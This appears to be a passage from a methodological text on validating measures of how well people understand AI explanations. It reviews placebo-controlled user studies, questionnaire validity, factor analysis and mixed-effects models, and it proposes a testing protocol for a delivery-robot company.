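| Predict performance on a new task or repair | High scorers repair no more robots than low scorers who identify failures equally well |

One bad result rarely settles whether a measure is valid. If a new display does not raise scores, the measure may be insensitive or the display may be useless, and researchers need other evidence to decide which.

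### Informative explanations and placebos

If the measure is valid, scores should rise with better explanations. To test this, researchers must rank the explanations without using the scores. Baer and colleagues could do so because they set the accuracy of each heatmap themselves. Far more people named the right pattern when shown fully correct heatmaps than when shown the least accurate ones.

With a real system, the ranking is harder to establish. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warns that user studies can suffer from confirmation bias when the explanation shown does not match the system's logic. Participants may do well and like the explanation, and the researchers may then wrongly conclude that it conveyed the system's reasoning. He proposes four measures of the explanation itself: the number of rules, the number of features it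 uses, its stability, and the difference in performance between the system and a transparent model that could replace it.

On that last measure, Rosenfeld treats the two models as equivalent if they perform equally well, but two models can both be right 95% of the time and make different mistakes for different reasons. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation matches a system should compare the models' individual decisions, and preferably also how those decisions change when the features mentioned in the explanation are altered.

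A placebo explanation, which contains no useful information, controls for the effect of simply being given an explanation. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience was small. An empty explanation might similarly make participants feel helped or prompt them to take more care. If a display raises scores no more than a placebo does, its content probably isn't responsible for the improvement.

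### When to claim a pension

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebo explanations with useful ones by asking 189 people, in three equal groups, to decide when to claim a US Social Security pension, a task few people know well. Participants saw the ages, lifespans and basic pension amounts of invented individuals and couples, and tried to choose the claiming ages that would bring in the most money. The reference answers came from an online calculator.

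Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages to file after each answer. One group received nothing more. A second group also received a placebo, such as a statement that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third also received an actionable explanation, for example that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without explanations, for bonus pay.

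| Average error | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

Shymanski and colleagues calculated two scores from the test answers and three from a survey. These are the p-values for each comparison, with values below .05 counting as significant:

| Measure | Actionable and placebo | Actionable and none | Placebo and none |
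|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | .0025 | .0733 | .4672 |
| Bonus pay | .0075 | .0362 | .8452 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | .4511 | .0811 | .6074 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | .843 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Explanatory power | .091 | Not asked | Not asked |

Both test scores separated actionable explanations from placebos, and none of the ratings did. The two scores came from the same answers, but only bonus pay separated actionable explanations from no explanation. The bonus for an answer fell by a quarter for each year of error, so answers that were four and eight years out both earned nothing. Researchers therefore need to choose their scoring rule before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one gives a significant result.

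The result also shows why a study needs a group with no explanation as well as a placebo group. Actionable explanations beat placebos by 0.53 years but beat no explanation by only 0.35, because the placebo group did slightly worse than the group without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the placebo left scores unchanged, and they ruled out a difference of half a year or more between the placebo group and the group without explanations. But this margin is larger than the whole benefit of actionable explanations over none, so by the same standard that benefit would count as negligible. A narrower margin would be a better test.

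Participants chose ages without having to give reasons, so the study validates a test of decisions, not of explanations. Somebody could learn "long life, file at 70" without knowing why waiting pays. If the researchers had asked for reasons, they could have used the placebo group to check their codebook. Some of its members would probably have written that filing at 70 "brings the most benefits in the long run". If coders had accepted this, the placebo would have raised explanation accuracy, and the researchers would have known that their codebook counted empty answers as correct.

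### Training and other tests

If a measure of explanation is valid, trained people should score higher on it than untrained people, provided that their training covered the ability being measured. Formal-methods experts did only slightly better than others in Siu's experiment, but this is not strong evidence against that test because their work may not have involved checking specifications by hand. For the delivery robots, a better comparison would be between people who have diagnosed a hundred close passes and people who have only watched them.

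Experts may also score higher because they know the vocabulary. A mechanic who writes "left proximity sensor occluded" may outscore a reviewer who writes "something was on its eye", even though both have correctly identified mud on the sensor as the cause. The company could avoid this by teaching every participant the names of the parts, then teaching a randomly chosen half how to diagnose failures. If the two halves then explained failures equally accurately but could repair different numbers of robots, the explanation test would probably be flawed.

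A valid score should also correlate with other tests of understanding, and less strongly with things it isn't meant to measure. If reviewers' free-text scores correlated more strongly with the length of their answers than with their ability to predict what the robot will do, the test would mainly measure how much people write.

When researchers have many such scores, they can use factor analysis. It looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations. With two factors, F₁ and F₂, a person's score on test j is

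scoreⱼ = aⱼF₁ + bⱼF₂ + eⱼ

Here aⱼ and bⱼ measure how strongly the test depends on each factor, and eⱼ is whatever the factors leave unexplained.

According to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), Sanneman and Shah used latent factor analysis to study reward alignment, which concerns how well an agent's reward function matches what people want. They identified two factors, "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". The review relates the first to representing people's values appropriately and the second to prioritising those values in a way people find agreeable. If the review is right, a single alignment score could fail to show which of the two was lacking.

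Factor analysis could test whether identification and explanation are separate abilities. Researchers would give each participant several tests of both. If all the scores depended on one factor, measuring explanation separately would add little. If identification scores depended mainly on one factor and explanation scores on another, reporting them separately would be justified. Researchers would need to test each ability in a mix of formats. If every identification test were multiple choice and every explanation test were free text, the two factors might only reflect skill at multiple choice and skill at writing.

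### Predicting performance on the real task

The most useful evidence would be that explanation accuracy predicts how well people do on a task they have not yet attempted. It should also add something to identification accuracy, or there would be little reason to collect it. The company could estimate

repairs = β₀ + β₁ × identification + β₂ × explanation

with "repairs" counted on a new set of robots. If β₂ were close to zero in a large study, reviewers who explained failures well would be no better at repairing robots than others who identified failures equally well. Das and colleagues' finding that people who were told a robot's cause of failure often chose better remedies suggests that β₂ should be positive. But it concerns what the display contained and not how well each person could explain.

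A score from a simplified task may fail to predict performance on the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

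In one experiment, 183 participants did forward simulation, in which they learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, participants decided for themselves whether the meal was over the limit, with the AI's recommendation to help them. Sixty-five of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** correct | 64% | 64% |
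| **Predicting the AI:** trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| **Own decision:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| **Own decision:** correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| **Own decision:** trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

The forward simulation results did not indicate that explanations showing similar plates would help people overrule the AI's mistakes. Trust was misleading. People trusted those explanations more in the simplified task, but when they made their own decisions in the real task, they put more trust in explanations based on ingredients, which left them more likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

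They suggest that people have to study the explanations to do forward simulation, but can skip them when making their own decisions. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations. Neither task asked participants why the AI had made a mistake, so someone who rejected its advice about a plate of churros might not have realised that it had mistaken them for sweet potato fries.

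### Realistic work and sensible outcomes

Researchers can also choose a poor measure of performance on the real task. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, report that this study concluded that explanations increased accuracy. They repeated the study under more realistic conditions, with the same three analysts reviewing purchases they had not seen before, and found no such benefit.

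The earlier study had made half of the purchases fraudulent, while the true rate among purchases sent for review was 15%. It had also counted every mistake equally and given analysts no option to refer a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the true rate and the option to refer, and scored decisions by the share of possible revenue the shop would lose through mistakes. They assumed that rejecting a genuine $100 purchase costs the shop $80 in lost sales and future business, and that approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

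The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. In five conditions, they saw a model's fraud score and an explanation of it. Three of these conditions used explanations from established methods, which list the features that most influenced the score. The other two used placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

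| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and fraud score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

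None of the real explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the fraud score alone, and together they made analysts slower. The placebos produced similar decisions. LIME had the highest accuracy and the greatest loss of revenue, although neither result differed significantly from the score alone. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because an analyst who approved every purchase would miss every fraud but still be right about 85% of the time, more often than under any condition in the table.

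The study is still weak evidence that the explanations were useless. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, or 15% of 500 purchases. The analysts also went through the conditions in sequence, with TreeSHAP the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

### Ratings as a substitute for a test

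Ratings are much easier to collect than reasons, so they would be a convenient substitute if both measured the same thing. The best-known questionnaire is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system. Users rate statements about the explanation, for example that it is satisfying, has enough detail and tells them how to use the system.

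The 2018 paper gives three kinds of evidence for the scale. The first is content validity, meaning that the statements cover what they should. Thirty-five people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each of nine statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. The content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and n is the number who endorse a statement. It is 0 if half of them do and 1 if all of them do. The averages for four groups of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and two fell below the 0.50 that the paper cites as a minimum. Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful" as an endorsement, whereas the original method counts only "essential". They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many judges found it confusing.

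The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of .86, which means answers to the statements tended to correlate. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because answers to statements about how attractive a display looks might correlate just as well.

Finally, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that just missed significance (p < .08). The paper prints F(1, 6) = .455, which would give a p of about .52, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight volunteers from one institute are too few to establish that. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly false, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an explanation that reads well but explains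 nothing would also score low.

Even a perfectly valid satisfaction scale would measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, satisfaction with the AI agent had almost no correlation with test error (−.07). Satisfaction with the practice and explanatory power correlated more strongly with error (−.39 and −.32), and people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors. But participants had seen their errors and bonuses before they filled in the survey, so they may have rated the practice highly because they knew they had done well. Ratings also predicted accuracy poorly in Baer and colleagues' study.

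People sometimes rate placebo explanations lower than real ones. The fraud analysts reported less confidence with random and irrelevant features than with real explanations, and they rated the information much lower. They were professionals, and a timestamp is an obviously poor reason to suspect fraud. But their confidence also rose when their decisions did not improve. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the fraud score alone.

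### Errors in "what" and "why"

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) used ratings to study the effects of incorrect explanations from a self-driving car in *What Did My Car Say?*, which is also a chapter of Kaufman's doctoral thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). They showed 232 people videos of simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one drive, the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the first version explains this accurately. In the second, the explanation is that the car is braking for a cyclist, which is right about what the car is doing but wrong about why. In the third, the explanation is that the car is merging right because of a cyclist, which is wrong about both.

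| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were significant, which shows that people reacted to a wrong reason even when the car described its action correctly. We cannot conclude that errors in "why" matter more than errors in "what", even though the first drop in satisfaction was much larger. The researchers did not test a wrong "what" with a correct "why", because they thought this combination implausible, and ratings that had already fallen to 3.13 had less room to fall further.

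Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the driving had not changed. This counts against the rating's validity if it is meant to measure how well the car drove in the video. But participants may have reasonably inferred that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might have poor vision, and worried about how it would drive next time.

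The ratings don't show whether participants could have explained the car's behaviour. Participants could see the pedestrian, so they could reject "cyclist" without knowing anything about how the car makes decisions. The driver whose car kept stopping near a traffic cone could not check the cause by looking, because the car was responding to a vehicle that did not exist. He might have been satisfied with a display that gave the cone as the reason for stopping.

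Ratings are the right measure for other purposes, such as assessing comfort and ease of use, which matter in their own right and which the person concerned can judge best. A passenger who feels uneasy may refuse to get into the car again, and an analyst who finds a display irritating may switch it off, however much they could have learned from it. Buçinca and colleagues recommend that researchers use ratings alongside measures of performance.

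### Faults in the design

Asking people for a reason may change what they identify, so a study with a valid measure can still produce misleading results. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making their own decisions about meals. Eight preferred the explanations with similar plates, as did most people in the prediction task, but most people who made the same decisions silently did not. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations, but they did not test this directly. The 11 were also mostly graduate students in a laboratory, whereas the others took part online.

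Having to explain every clip may make a reviewer better at identifying unsafe approaches than she would be at work. Preventing her from changing her answer keeps the question about causes from affecting her classification of the current clip, but she may watch the next clip differently because she expects the question. The company can measure this effect by asking a randomly chosen group of reviewers only to classify the clips, then comparing their accuracy with that of reviewers who also explain them.

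Another fault is to treat repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. Suppose that 20 reviewers each judge 30 clips, giving 600 answers. If ρ is the correlation between answers from the same reviewer and m is the number of answers each gives, the 600 answers carry about as much information for comparing two groups of reviewers as

600 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.2, this is 600 / 6.8, or about 88. An analysis that assumed 600 could find a significant difference between displays when one group merely had a few unusually good reviewers.

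Kaufman and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed-effects model, which lets each person and each driving scenario have its own average rating. The scenarios matter as much as the people. The researchers compared explanation errors that would have caused an accident, had the car acted on them, with errors that would not. They had thousands of ratings but only 24 scenarios, so the comparison had 22 degrees of freedom. Showing the same videos to another thousand people would hardly have helped, because the dangerous errors might by chance be in scenarios that people dislike anyway.

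Testing only a few situations also limits what researchers can conclude about new ones. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) used five traffic scenes to test a system that answers passengers' questions. This is a reasonable first trial, but people's judgements of five scenes can't show how they would judge explanations of driving in general. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly explains five close passes caused by mud may be unable to explain one with a different cause.

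### A protocol for scoring both abilities

The delivery company could test a new display as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** Decide that "why" means the cause of the robot's distance from the pedestrian. Have several experts write reference answers independently, and test the causes by removing them in a simulator.
2. **Choose the clips.** Include safe and unsafe approaches, several clips for each cause, and some in which people jump for no good reason or fail to jump when they should.
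3. **Prepare the displays.** Check that the new explanations match what the planner did. Write placebos of the same length that only restate what the clip shows.
4. **Assign reviewers at random** to the new display, the placebo or no explanation. Within each group, ask a random third only for the class.
5. **Train, then test.** Let reviewers practise with their display, then remove it and use new clips. Ask for the class, lock the answer, and ask for the cause and a confidence rating. Do this for safe clips too.
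6. **Score the answers blind.** Two coders who do not know which display a reviewer used apply a codebook written in advance. Report all four combinations of right and wrong identification and explanation, the joint score, and results for safe and unsafe clips separately.
7. **Collect ratings** before reviewers learn their scores.
8. **Set a new task.** A week later, ask the same reviewers to repair robots with unfamiliar combinations of faults.
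9. **Analyse people and clips together** in a mixed-effects model, with the main comparison and the smallest difference worth having chosen beforehand.

Removing the display in step 5 stops reviewers from copying the answer, but it makes the test less like their actual work if they will always have the display. In that case, the company should add a second test with the display on. Step 2 involves a similar compromise because unsafe approaches may be rare on real pavements, so a realistic test would need a great many clips to include enough of them. The company could use a higher proportion of unsafe clips, but the fraud study suggests that it should then check the result at the true rate before buying anything.

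The company should use a pilot study to choose the number of reviewers and clips, since the number needed depends on how much both vary. If placebos raise the joint score, or the score does not predict repairs, the measure may not be valid, and the company should revise the test before using it to judge the display.

### Proposals for a common standard

Different laboratories can compare their results only if they measure the same things. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, researchers tried to agree on reusable designs. Their report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), describes some of the difficulties. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, some of which were the same property under different names. Another, Nava Tintarev, pointed out that researchers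 had rarely repeated one another's studies.

The report recommends measuring both self-reported ("perceived") and tested ("actual") understanding to show who is overconfident. It also recommends asking for a confidence rating with each question, and analysing individual questions as well as the total score, because questions differ in difficulty. Before any user study, researchers should check that the displayed explanation reflects the model's decisions and stays similar for similar inputs.

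Other recommendations depend on what the explanation is for. If developers will use it to improve a model, Stumpf and colleagues recommend that researchers compare how much developers improve the model with and without it. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, since developers might have improved the model anyway. If auditors will use it to check a system for unfairness or danger, Stumpf and colleagues give priority to the auditors' actual understanding, how accurate and stable the explanations are, and how many cases they cover.

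It also lists the auditor's self-reported trust in the system as an important measure for audits. This seems mistaken if more trust counts as a better result, because an explanation that helps an auditor discover discrimination ought to reduce her trust.

The proposals do not clearly separate identification from explanation. The report defines actual understanding as how accurately a user understands the model, its inputs, its outputs and its explanations. One laboratory could apply this definition by asking people which clips are unsafe, and another by asking what caused each close pass. Both would report "actual understanding", but readers could not compare the results. Speith suggests that researchers state exactly what they expect people to understand. This would help, particularly if they also had to report whether participants named a class, gave a reason or did both.
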